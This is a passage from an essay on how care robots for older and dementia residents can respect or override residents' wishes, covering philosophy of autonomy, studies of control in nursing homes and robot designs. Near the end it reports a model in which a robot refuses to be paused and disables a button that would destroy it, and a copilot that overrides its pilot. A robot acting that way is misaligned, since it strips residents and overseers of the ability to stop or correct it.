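A resident with dementia can have wishes that conflict with those she held before. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes should govern once she has lost the capacity to direct her life. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying food or music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. In his view, a person exercises autonomy by shaping her life according to her own convictions, and someone with severe dementia can no longer do that.

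Dworkin's example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. She enjoys her paintings, her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and a mystery novel that she never gets any further into. Dworkin imagined that, while competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed Alzheimer's. He concluded that treating her for pneumonia would then violate her autonomy, although there might be other reasons to treat her.

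Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that people who write such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them. Many also live from day to day without the overall plan that Dworkin attributes to them. Most importantly, she argued, Margo has interests now, and letting a contented woman die because of what she once believed neglects the patient whom doctors can help or harm.

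In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's view of autonomy, arguing that a person who can still value things doesn't need to grasp her life as a whole to be autonomous. Valuing is more than wanting. Someone who values looking after her family thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about them, but she might be glad to lose a craving for biscuits. Many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things well after they lose the ability to plan. Jaworska concluded that others should respect what these people value now and help them act on it.

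Jaworska's argument seems the most useful of the three in daily care because it gives carers something to look for in the resident. It helps less with a resident who no longer values anything in Jaworska's sense, and a robot would have trouble telling a value from a craving.

Relatives may lean towards Dworkin's view. For *A qualitative study of family members’ perspectives regarding decision-making*, Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 relatives of residents in three Norwegian nursing homes. Most of the residents had some degree of dementia. The relatives thought staff accepted refusals of food, washing and other care too easily, and they tended to regard a resident's earlier standards as the true ones. One said, "If Dad refuses these things, there's something wrong."

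The relatives were probably right sometimes to look for a hidden obstacle behind a refusal. One daughter first said that her father's standards had slipped with age, then explained that he refused care because it hurt. If so, his values hadn't changed, and relieving the pain would help him more than either obeying or overruling him. But relatives also looked for hidden obstacles when the resident's thinking was clear, and such a resident may simply have stopped caring about a daily shave.

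The relatives suggested that staff judge by how the resident feels afterwards. If she is content after a shower she refused, staff should continue to shower her, and if she is resentful, they should respect her refusal in future. This takes her present feelings seriously, but it requires staff to override her at least once. It can also mislead them if she has memory loss. She may be cheerful ten minutes later because she has forgotten what happened. If a robot turned a resident back at the door, the fact that she was calm an hour later would be very weak evidence that she hadn't wanted to leave.

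### A resident who once agreed to be stopped

Suppose a woman asked her care home, soon after being diagnosed with dementia, to have the robot stop her if she tried to leave alone at night. Three years later she is at the door at nine in the evening with her coat on, saying she wants to go home.

If she has the capacity to make this decision, the agreement shouldn't bind her. She may understand that it is dark, remember what she agreed and still want ten minutes outside. People are entitled to change their minds, and even Dworkin gives earlier wishes priority only after a person has lost the capacity to direct her own life.

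If she lacks capacity, Dworkin would need to know why she made the agreement. If she dreaded neighbours finding her in the street in her nightdress, the agreement expresses how she wanted her life to go and should carry considerable weight. If she was only afraid of traffic, staff can judge that danger tonight without consulting the agreement.

Under Dresser's approach, a carer would consider the danger and distress she faces tonight. That could justify stopping her beside a main road but not at the door of a walled garden. Following Jaworska, a carer would find out what "home" means to her. If she believes that her children are waiting for their supper, the carer could take that concern seriously by phoning her daughter rather than just shutting the door. A short walk with somebody would probably satisfy all three philosophers better than blocking her, if somebody is free to go with her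 at nine o'clock.

The robot might treat her agreement as evidence, using the same calculation as for "let me pass". Suppose the agreement lowers its starting estimate that she really wants to leave from 0.3 to 0.1. If her words match her wishes 60 percent of the time, one request raises the estimate to only 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14. She would have to ask six times to raise it above one half, compared with three times without the agreement. The three extra requests would depend on a designer's guess about how much an agreement made three years ago reveals about what she wants tonight.

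Her protests may also matter to a court. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled its 2014 Cheshire West decision, as Souresh and Cairns (2026) explain in *A new era for detention in care*. Practitioners had used that decision's "acid test" to decide when legal safeguards applied to people deprived of their liberty, and its loss alarmed disability charities, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*.

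Judges have since given objections considerable weight. *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) describes a case in which a person's objections to a curfew helped to establish a deprivation of liberty. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports another, in which Judge Hilder called a woman who objected as loudly and often as her condition allowed "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. A robot that stores a person's earlier agreement but does not record their current objections would therefore lose some of the most relevant evidence.

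### What an advance agreement can do

Draper and Sorell recommend an agreement before a robot is placed in an older person's home. The provider would meet the older person, explain what the robot can do, ask which functions she would find useful and tell her how she can refuse or withdraw. She could try living with the robot, and perhaps then without it again. She could normally veto sharing her data with particular people. If she repeatedly failed to cooperate, the provider would discuss the evidence with her and consider removing the robot.

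This is a sensible way to handle ordinary disagreements. Draper and colleagues add that, by the norms of health care ethics, neither the robot nor anyone else should force a person to keep cooperating against their will.

The threat of removing the robot is serious for a resident who can't manage without it. One relative in the focus groups wanted older people to sign that they accepted the robot "instead of going into a care home". Someone who signs on those terms may do so mainly because she fears losing her home, so the provider can't treat every later refusal as breaking an agreement she made freely.

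Draper and Sorell consider letting people pause the robot's monitoring for short periods, for instance to have a private conversation. They note that an abusive carer could pressure a resident into pausing it, though she might be no worse off than if she had never had a robot.

An agreement to be stopped is harder to defend than an agreement about reminders or data. Philosophers call such arrangements Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses knew the danger, expected to beg for release and would be free again once the ship had passed. But a woman who agrees to be stopped at a door may be stopped for years, in a state of mind she had never experienced when she agreed. She may also never recover enough to say whether the agreement was a good idea.

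Under English law, an advance refusal of medical treatment can be binding, but it no longer applies if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Permission to confine someone should be no harder to revoke, and putting on a coat and asking to leave is plainly inconsistent with wanting to be kept in.

So the agreement is a good reason for the robot to call a carer quickly, but not for it to hold the door shut. The agreement would help the carer more if it recorded the resident's reasons along with her instruction. Unlike a "block door" setting, a note such as "I don't want Anna to have to search the streets for me again" gives a nurse something to talk about with the resident at nine in the evening.

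## What losing control does to residents over time

When a robot stops the woman at the garden door once, she misses a walk. Over a year of daily refusals, her legs may weaken, she may give up asking, and eventually she may no longer want to go. The evidence for these slow changes comes mostly from care given by people, because most robot trials end within weeks.

### Abilities that fade without practice

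The simplest effect is muscle loss. In an experiment published in 2007 by Kortebein and colleagues, about a dozen healthy older volunteers lost nearly a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs during ten days in bed. Few residents are that inactive, but one who gives up her only daily walk gets closer to it.

Help can also worsen performance on tasks that need hardly any strength. In 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer gave 72 nursing-home residents a simple jigsaw puzzle. During practice sessions, staff helped some residents place the pieces and only encouraged others. When the residents later did the puzzle alone, the encouraged group had improved and the helped group had got worse. A few sessions are too short for people to lose dexterity, so the helped residents had more likely lost confidence or learned to wait for the next piece.

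The closest test of this with a robot is a trial by Hornby and colleagues (2008), in which 48 people who could still walk after a stroke had twelve half-hour treadmill sessions. A robot guided the legs of half the participants, while a therapist helped the others only as much as necessary. The therapist's group gained about twice as much walking speed. One explanation is that the robot moved people's legs whether or not they tried. This is evidence of slower recovery rather than lost ability, and it comes from a treadmill robot rather than a care robot. Still, a robot that fetches and carries could remove effort in a similar way.

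### When asking stops working

In the 1960s, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when escape was easy. They called this learned helplessness. In 2016 they revised the theory, arguing that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events and that animals instead learn that they have control. If this holds for people, a resident may become passive because nothing she says has changed anything lately, even without a long series of failed attempts to get her way.

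Margret Baltes, a psychologist who studied ageing, described another way residents become dependent. Baltes and colleagues watched nursing-home residents wash, dress and eat, and recorded how staff responded from moment to moment. When a resident waited for help or accepted it, staff nearly always responded with help and attention. When she managed by herself, they mostly ignored her. A resident in such a home still has some control, because she can reliably bring people to her room by needing help.

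The two accounts suggest different remedies. A helpless resident needs to find that her actions have effects. A resident who has learned dependence already knows that they do, but she needs to have company even when she can button her own cardigan.

Observation alone can't prove that the staff's responses caused the dependence, since frailer residents would get more help anyway. Baltes and colleagues found better evidence when they trained staff to support what residents did for themselves, and the residents then did more. A robot that approaches a resident only when she has missed a pill or failed to get up would repeat the pattern Baltes saw, because it would ignore her when she copes. A designer could cause this unintentionally by programming the robot to respond only to problems.

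### Wishes that shrink to fit

People can unconsciously limit their wishes to what they can have. The philosopher Jon Elster explained these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with Aesop's fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He distinguished them from a deliberate decision to want less. A resident who is never allowed into the garden may come to find it cold and dull, and say so sincerely.

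Wanting less can also be healthy. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67*, a study of psychological factors in survival, lists disengaging from goals among the strategies that may help older people keep a sense of control. A woman who takes up cards because she can no longer manage the hill behind her house has adapted well. It is different if she loses interest in the garden because somebody keeps the door shut, since she could still go there if it were open. Her contentment indoors then seems to justify the restriction that produced it.

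A resident's silence can mislead a robot even before her wishes change. Suppose a robot at the door starts with even odds that she wants to go out. It assumes that she would ask on 60 percent of days if she wanted to go and on 5 percent if she didn't. Each day without a request multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, so after five such days the robot estimates a chance of about 1 percent that she wants to go.

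Now suppose the robot made her turn back so often last month that she has nearly given up and asks on only 6 percent of the days when she wants to go. Each day she doesn't ask should then multiply the odds that she wants to go by 0.94 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.99, so five such days are almost no evidence either way.

| Estimated chance that she wants to go out | Robot assumes she would keep asking | Robot allows for her having given up |
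|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After five silent days | 1% | 49% |
| After she asks on the sixth day | 14% | 53% |

If the robot obeys only when the chance is above one half, the first version refuses her on the sixth day, which gives her another reason not to ask. It then counts her silence as evidence for refusing, even though its own refusals caused that silence. More data of the same kind makes the error worse.

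A better assumption about how often she asks corrects the estimate only while she still wants to go. If she no longer does, a perfect robot would correctly conclude that she doesn't want to go out, but it would be wrong to infer that she loses nothing when the door stays closed. To find out whether she does, somebody would have to take her outside a few times and then ask her. This loop follows from the arithmetic, and experiments have yet to establish how often it occurs with real residents.

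Some residents seldom ask for things, and refusals are not the only reason. For *Residents’ experiences of paternalism in nursing homes*, Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 residents of two Norwegian homes after seven or eight weeks of observation. Caregivers had told one resident to signal whenever they could help, but the resident was "very wary" of doing so and believed that relations with the staff were good because "I burden them as little as possible". Software that measured contentment by counting requests would probably rate this resident among the most contented in the home.

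### Experiments that gave residents more control

If losing control harms residents, giving some of it back should help them. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, tested this in a Connecticut nursing home. They suspected that residents' poor condition came partly from having almost no decisions to make and was therefore partly reversible.

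The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, she emphasised the residents' responsibility for themselves. *Flipping Patients and Frames* (Zukier, 2017) recounts that they could decide how to arrange their furniture and spend their time, and that each could have a plant to look after. On the second floor, she emphasised the staff's responsibility for the residents' happiness. Those residents also got plants, but the staff watered them.

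The fourth-floor residents became more alert and active than those on the second floor, and their general sense of well-being improved. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports happiness ratings from the 45 residents who supplied them, about half of those in the experiment. From one week before the meetings to three weeks after, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant.

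Part of that difference may reflect harm on the second floor rather than benefit on the fourth, since the administrator had just told the second-floor residents that other people would take care of things. That message resembles the promise of many care products, so it would be useful to know what effect it had on its own. The experiment can't show this because it had no third group that received no message.

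The researchers also assigned whole floors to the two conditions, not individual residents. Each message went to only one floor, so a popular nurse or a flu outbreak on either floor could have produced the result. Hall adds in *Hotels and houseplants*, a critical article in The Skeptic, that the floors might have differed in sunlight or cleanliness. The researchers had chosen floors with similar residents, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

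### The houseplants and the death rate

The experiment is famous largely because of a follow-up that Rodin and Langer published in 1977. After 18 months, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably, and fewer of them had died (7 of 47, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor).

The paper originally gave this difference a z-score of 3.14. A z-score measures how far a result is from what chance alone would be expected to produce, and 3.14 would be very strong evidence. A year later the journal printed a correction that lowered the figure to 1.73, called the result "only marginally significant", and advised interpreting it more cautiously. If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

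Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but the corrected figures don't show that either, because the experiment was far too small to answer a question about survival. A standard calculation from the numbers of deaths gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in death rates, from about 32 percentage points lower on the fourth floor to 2 points higher. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the residents as if the researchers had assigned them individually.

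Few people seem to have noticed the correction. McKnight's reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* that the psychologist James Coyne had counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. In 2017, Zukier still described the mortality difference as significant.

### Visits that residents could control

Richard Schulz published a better-designed experiment in the same year as Langer and Rodin's first paper. He randomly assigned 40 retirement home residents to four groups, and students visited three of them. Residents in the first group decided when visits took place and how long they lasted. In the second, the visitor told residents in advance when to expect a visit. In the third, visitors came unannounced. The fourth group had no visits.

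Residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health and well-being than those who had unannounced visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect a visitor did about equally well, so predictability may explain much of what people attribute to control. A robot that always comes at ten could provide that predictability without letting the resident decide anything. However, the visits in the experiment were pleasant, so it is not evidence that predictability helps in the same way with unwelcome events.

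Schulz and Barbara Hanusa returned 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits had ended. The two groups that had improved had lost their gains and declined sharply, while the others had stayed roughly stable. Schulz and Hanusa thought the explanation might be what residents believed had caused their improvement. A resident who learns that she can run her own life can keep believing it after the researchers leave, but one who controlled only the timing of a student's visits loses that control when the visits end.

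Each group had about ten people, so the decline could be partly due to chance. It is still a warning for anyone who plans a short robot trial. A resident who gets used to a device that does what she asks, and then loses it when the funding ends, could be worse off than if she had never had it.

*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a 2026 paper on the social causes of ageing, holds that nursing-home life itself makes residents more dependent, which fits what Baltes saw. It cites a home where adverse health events fell after managers made the layout and routines more homelike. But when a home changes its layout and routines together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from residents' having more say.

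### Sense of control and survival

Recent population studies avoid the problem of small samples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, used data on 22,793 Americans over 50 and their spouses, 5,027 of whom died during the 12-year study. Participants rated ten statements, such as "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do". After adjustment for health, habits and circumstances, the quarter with the strongest sense of control had a 21 percent lower death rate than the quarter with the weakest (hazard ratio 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.87).

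The differences were larger for changes over time. Compared with people whose scores stayed the same, the death rate was 81 percent higher among those whose scores fell and 42 percent lower among those whose scores rose. The data can't establish that the link is causal, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. People who are becoming seriously ill have good reason to feel that they are losing control, and 84 percent of all the deaths were among participants whose scores had fallen. Another of the ten statements is "I can do the things that I want to do", which someone with failing lungs will rate low because of the illness. The study adjusted for health mainly by using people's own rating of it as good or bad and whether they were bedridden, so illness could still have substantially affected both the score and the risk of dying.

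Fewer than 4 percent of the participants were 85 or older at the start, so the study is also weak evidence about the typical care-home resident. It makes harm from losing control more plausible, but provides no estimate of how a resident's life expectancy would change if a robot took over some of her decisions.

### How residents experience being overruled

The residents Mortensen and colleagues interviewed took it for granted that caregivers made most of the decisions, but they minded being left out. One woman in a rehabilitation unit discovered that her children and the staff had extended her stay without telling her. She agreed with their reasons, since her children worked and she couldn't manage alone, but she still thought the way they had done it was "awful".

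The same woman was glad that caregivers did not always accept her refusals. When she said no to an exercise, they told her she could do a little more, and she usually could. She valued having "someone who does not give up until I really must give up". Another resident said the physiotherapists also pushed residents, but stopped when a leg gave way and the resident said no.

One man had treated his own chronic ulcer for years before moving into the home. He wanted to keep doing so because he doubted that some of the caregivers knew how. But he welcomed the home's timetable. When he lived alone, he had missed social events that started at eleven because he hadn't had breakfast yet.

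Mortensen and colleagues conclude that residents can experience paternalism as dignifying if they can resist it, if it serves their own goals, and if it implies that the caregiver thinks they are capable. It is debasing when it excludes or underestimates them, including when it assumes they are too fragile to withstand a little pressure. This seriously challenges the idea that a robot should give up at the first "no". If a robot always did so, the woman in the rehabilitation unit might end up weaker, and she might conclude that nobody expected much of her.

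Residents' approval may be unreliable, however, because nurses chose whom to invite and the interviewees lived among norms of modesty and gratitude. One resident who had broken those norms said that people no longer answered her "Good morning". Residents may say they welcome pressure partly because good residents are expected to, so adapted preferences can affect interviews as well as behaviour. The woman's account is more convincing than most because she also criticised the same staff over her extended stay.

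It is also uncertain whether a robot could give her what she valued. A physiotherapist who says "you can do a little more" has watched her do it. If a robot repeats the same words on a schedule, they express no confidence in her, although she might think they do.

### Help that extends what people can do

Residents can also get too little help. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says in a report on nursing homes that surroundings can demand too little of residents, which leads to boredom, anxiety and depression, but that less competent people struggle when surroundings demand too much. A woman who spends her whole morning getting dressed keeps that skill but has no time that morning for anything else. Baltes came to see some dependence as sensible because accepting help with one task can save strength for another that matters more.

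Hospital research shows that well-placed help can preserve abilities. Doctors at an American teaching hospital randomly assigned 651 patients aged 70 or over to usual care or to a unit designed to keep them independent. The unit had handrails, uncluttered corridors and large clocks, and its nurses followed protocols for preventing disability. About 34 percent of the unit's patients were better at basic activities such as washing and dressing when they left than when they arrived, compared with 24 percent under usual care. Fewer of the unit's patients went on to long-term institutions. The unit also reviewed patients' medicines and planned their return home, so the results can't be attributed to the handrails alone.

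Robots can extend abilities too, at least while people are using them. Some drivers in the CARMEN wheelchair trial could finish a household course only when the chair shared the steering. Without that help they would have had no driving to practise, so it did not replace practice. The effect of the same assistance can change with a resident's condition. If a robot fetches water while a resident's sprained ankle heals, it makes recovery easier, but if it is still fetching the water six months later, it may have replaced the resident's longest walk of the day.

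Researchers have measured these immediate gains, short-term training results and people's feelings of control. They have not followed residents and care robots for long enough to see whether residents lose abilities, stop making requests or come to want less. The home trial of reminder robots in three European countries lasted six weeks at most, and the automatic driving experiment did not test the woman's fear that she would forget how to drive.

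Predictions about robots based on human care could also be too pessimistic. Staff often dress a resident who could dress herself, because they have ten minutes and she needs thirty. A robot doesn't have to hurry to the next room, so a designer could have it wait and keep her company while she does up her own buttons.

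## Designs that leave the decision with the resident

A robot that waits while a resident buttons her own cardigan leaves the task to her, but someone else may have chosen the cardigan. Researchers have proposed several ways to leave such choices to her as well. She could set the robot's limits herself, or the robot could ask before it acts. Its software could be designed to keep as many options open to her as possible, or its makers could forbid it to overrule her at all.

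### Limits that the resident sets

Adjustable robot autonomy lets the resident decide, task by task, what the robot may do without asking her first. She might let it fetch her glasses whenever she seems to be looking for them, but require it to ask before it opens her wardrobe or rings her son.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, discussed such limits with four people aged 70 to 90, using videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the house. All four were happy for the cart to come by itself when their hands were full. One also liked the idea of using it as a seat, but wanted it to come for that purpose only on request. A single setting from "cautious" to "helpful" would therefore not have suited this person, even for the cart alone. Participants often wanted the furniture to ask before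 it closed a drawer or moved, so that it wouldn't startle or hurt them.

We can't tell from four people who watched videos what most residents would choose after a month with the furniture. The prototype also senses much less than their rules require. It can detect someone approaching, but Lee and colleagues have only sketched the camera and language-model software that would interpret what the person is doing.

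People's reasons for limiting what a robot does can be impossible to guess from outside. For *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94 in their own homes. One man would not let a robot feed his dog, because feeding time was when the two of them "talked". A designer who ranked tasks by danger would probably have made feeding the dog one of the first to automate. A woman refused help with bathing because her late husband used to help her and "I don't need the memories". Some participants would let a robot chop vegetables but not choose the ingredients.

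A robot with twelve tasks and separate rules for day and night would need 24 decisions from the resident before it could do anything for her. Many people would presumably keep the factory settings, so the manufacturer would be making the decisions for them. It might be better for the robot to ask about everything at first and let her relax the rules as she goes, by saying "yes, and you needn't ask next time". But she may say that in a hurry one morning and forget it, so the robot should remind her now and then of what she has allowed.

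The right setting can also differ between the stages of a single task. An's example is looking up health information. At the low end, the agent waits for a person to ask a question, searches the sources she names and shows her the top results. At the high end, it suggests topics, picks sources based on her past searches and highlights what it expects to interest her. She could ask every question herself and still read only what the agent had selected. Researchers also lack a suitable way to measure whether such settings work. An plans to adapt psychological questionnaires on autonomy, adding items on whether people feel able to direct the conversation and change the agent's behaviour.

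### When a question is worth the interruption

The robot can ask when it is unsure, instead of relying on settings. The usual rule for when to ask comes from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as the expected benefit of acting after the answer, minus the expected benefit of acting now, minus a penalty for asking. The robot asks only if the net value is positive.

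Suppose the robot estimates a 0.7 chance that a resident wants her curtains drawn. With the same scores as in the off-switch example (10 if she does, −10 if she is still watching the sky), drawing them without asking has an expected score of 4. Asking first, and drawing them only after a clear yes, has an expected score of 7 minus a penalty for interrupting her. The robot should therefore ask if that penalty is less than 3.

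If she has a switch by her chair that reopens the curtains, a wrong guess might score only −1. Acting without asking then scores 7 − 0.3 = 6.7, so her answer would add only 0.3 and the robot has little reason to ask first. Orpwood's cooker cut-off was acceptable for the same reason. The reasoning fails if she can't reach the switch.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a rule of this kind into a language-model assistant. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and simulates how she would answer a possible question in each case. It then compares asking with acting at once, allowing for the chance that she corrects it afterwards. In a test on planning household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent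 and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning, so a robot that reasons more won't necessarily consult people more.

The users in these tests were also language models, so unlike a resident, they didn't get tired of the questions. Suppose the robot faces 20 decisions like the one about the curtains in a day. Each answer is worth 3, and the designer has assumed that every question places a burden of 0.5 on the resident, so the robot asks all 20. But if the burden is 0.5 for the first question and grows by 0.5 with each one after that, it totals 105, while the answers are worth only 60.

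| Questions in a day | Worth of the answers | Cost the designer assumed | Cost to her | Net result for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | +7.5 |
| 11 | 33 | 5.5 | 33 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 105 | −45 |

Twenty questions leave her much worse off than if the robot had guessed each time. Five or six would have been best. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the moment of an interruption affected how well people did their task. The robot can also avoid some questions by finding out for itself, for example, whether it is dark outside.

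However, penalising questions too heavily brings the overrides back. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot that has to diagnose and repair its own failure should ask a question. With a penalty of 3 per question, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is right less than 59 percent of the time. With a penalty of 6 the threshold drops to 24 percent, and with a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. A resident who complains about the questions may therefore get a robot that guesses more. *PACT* (2026) scores robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks one question per step and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.45, while one that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6. That seems a poor way to choose a robot for someone who can't easily undo its mistakes.

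A robot may stop asking a resident what she wants if it treats her answers as unreliable. If it assumes that her words match her wishes only 60 percent of the time, a "no" to drawing the curtains lowers its estimate of the probability that she wants them drawn from 0.7 to 0.28 ÷ 0.46 = 0.61. That is still above one half, so it would draw them anyway. Since neither answer would change what it does, the robot doesn't ask. A note in her record that says "confused" could thus stop the questions altogether, and she might think the robot was being tactful.

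In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) model mistakes in a way that treats the resident better. Their robot asks her to confirm an order in case she gave it by accident, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise she could never get what she wants. If she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and a delay does her little harm, one confirmation is best. The same formula gives two confirmations at 30 percent, but only one at 48 percent, because she is then so likely to make a mistake when confirming an order she meant.

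Like the obedience model, the value-of-information rule treats the resident's answer as evidence rather than as a decision. A robot that is 99 percent sure she would like to get out of bed gains almost nothing by asking, but it still should not lift her unless she says yes. Designers should require consent for anything that involves her body, her visitors or her front door, however confident the robot is, and use the calculation only for minor matters such as the curtains.

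### Counting the options open to her

A robot might help a resident without working out what she wants, simply by making sure that what she does has an effect. Researchers call this effect empowerment. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it for a given situation s as

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′ | s) over all the ways she might choose her actions.

A stands for the resident's actions over some period, S′ for her situation at the end of it, and I for their mutual information, which is how much you can learn about where she ends up from knowing her actions. If she can reliably get to any of eight rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If locked doors leave her only two rooms, it falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

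Which room she reaches must depend on her actions. If a robot wheeled her to one of the eight at random, she would eventually see all of them, but her empowerment would be 0. Unreliable control also lowers her empowerment. With two rooms and a wheelchair that takes her to the wrong one 10 percent of the time, it is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), added the person's empowerment to a robot's usual objectives. They first simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that only the robot could move. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal succeeded every time when it had only two possible goals to consider, both correctly specified. When it had to consider every square and the person started in the centre, it succeeded in half the trials. In the failures, it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then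 stood next to the block and waited, so the robot had nothing more to learn from. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took more steps.

They then tested the idea on 20 people aged 21 to 49, who had to land a spacecraft in a video game with help from a software copilot. As a rough substitute for empowerment, the copilot measured how widely the craft's position varied over simulated flights. Participants landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one that lacked the measure. They also tended to feel more in control with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

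When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more options than one that has landed. A care robot with the same fault might keep a resident standing in the hall, where she could still go into any room, and discourage her from sitting down.

Later work has made the idea practical for larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the maximum with "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens, given how she actually behaves. This measure is far easier to estimate, and the researchers used it to train an assistant for a cooperative cooking game. But if a care resident has given up trying the garden door, her actual behaviour no longer includes it, so locking the door would not reduce her effective empowerment.

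Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a similar objective to an assistant for programmers. They trained it to write only the next stretch of code that was easy to predict, and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred it to a standard assistant, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. A care robot could likewise bring a resident's clean clothes and leave the choice of cardigan to the resident. But people don't always want to hand over a predictable task. The dog owner, for example, may still want to feed the dog, even though that is the easiest part of the day to predict.

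### Options that don't matter, and other people's options

Empowerment counts options whether or not anyone wants them. A bedside lamp with 64 colours gives a resident 6 bits, while the choice between staying in and going to the garden gives her 1 bit. A robot that maximised empowerment and could provide only one of these would install the lamp. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer a device with unlimited influence over irrelevant details to one that lets a person achieve every goal she might have. They conclude that only measures of whether people would attain their goals can offer a guarantee.

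Heitzig and Potham had proposed such a measure a few months earlier. For each goal a person might have, their robot estimates the chance that she would achieve it if she tried. It then raises each chance to a power, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. The robot doesn't need to know which goal she has, but it does need a list of possible goals, so somebody must decide whether "sit in the garden alone" is on it.

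Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for human error, so a robot that uses it would not overwhelm people with choices. With their preferred settings, they find that the best number of equally reachable options is about e^β − 1, where β is again the reliability of the person's choices. At 90 percent reliability (β = 2.2), the robot would offer a resident eight dishes. At 60 percent (β = 0.4), the formula gives less than one, so the robot would offer her a single dish, whereas most carers would show her two plates and see which one she reached for.

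A robot that maximises a resident's long-term empowerment may also restrict her for safety, because an injury could reduce her future options. Suppose she can get to eight places, including the garden, and a fall would confine her to one room for good. Going out leaves her an expected 3(1 − p) bits of empowerment, where p is the risk of a fall, and staying in leaves her log₂ 7 = 2.81. The robot would therefore stop her whenever p exceeded about 6 percent. If the garden and her bedroom were her only two places, it would let her go at almost any risk, because keeping her in would leave her with one room, the same as a fall. I like that the rule protects an outing when she has few other options, but it still allows the robot to stop her for her own good when she has seven other places to go.

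In Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot usually lets a person pause it, but not if it adds too much to what she can do or if she seems too likely to press the button. The residents who depend on it most might therefore be unable to turn it off. The robot would also usually disable a button that would destroy it. These results are theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach before anyone relies on it.

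In a care home, a robot that gives one person more options may leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps a user while a bystander moves around the same small grid. They counted how often the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had moved at random.

| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
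|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the two objectives is significant only in the lower two rows. An assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander whenever he got in the way. An assistant that maximised empowerment did less harm, but it sometimes occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach. Similarly, in a corridor shared by two wheelchair users, a robot could move a laundry cart out of one resident's way and leave it outside her neighbour's door.

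Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the two people's empowerment together. Among the 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. A home with 40 residents would have to decide how much weight to give each of them, which can't be determined mathematically.

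### A ban on overruling her

Designers could avoid these calculations by ruling out paternalism. ROB-IN is a publicly funded Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and can largely look after themselves. The robot would fetch things, call relatives, lead exercises and collect health information for caregivers. In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) argues that such a robot should never act paternalistically without human supervision.

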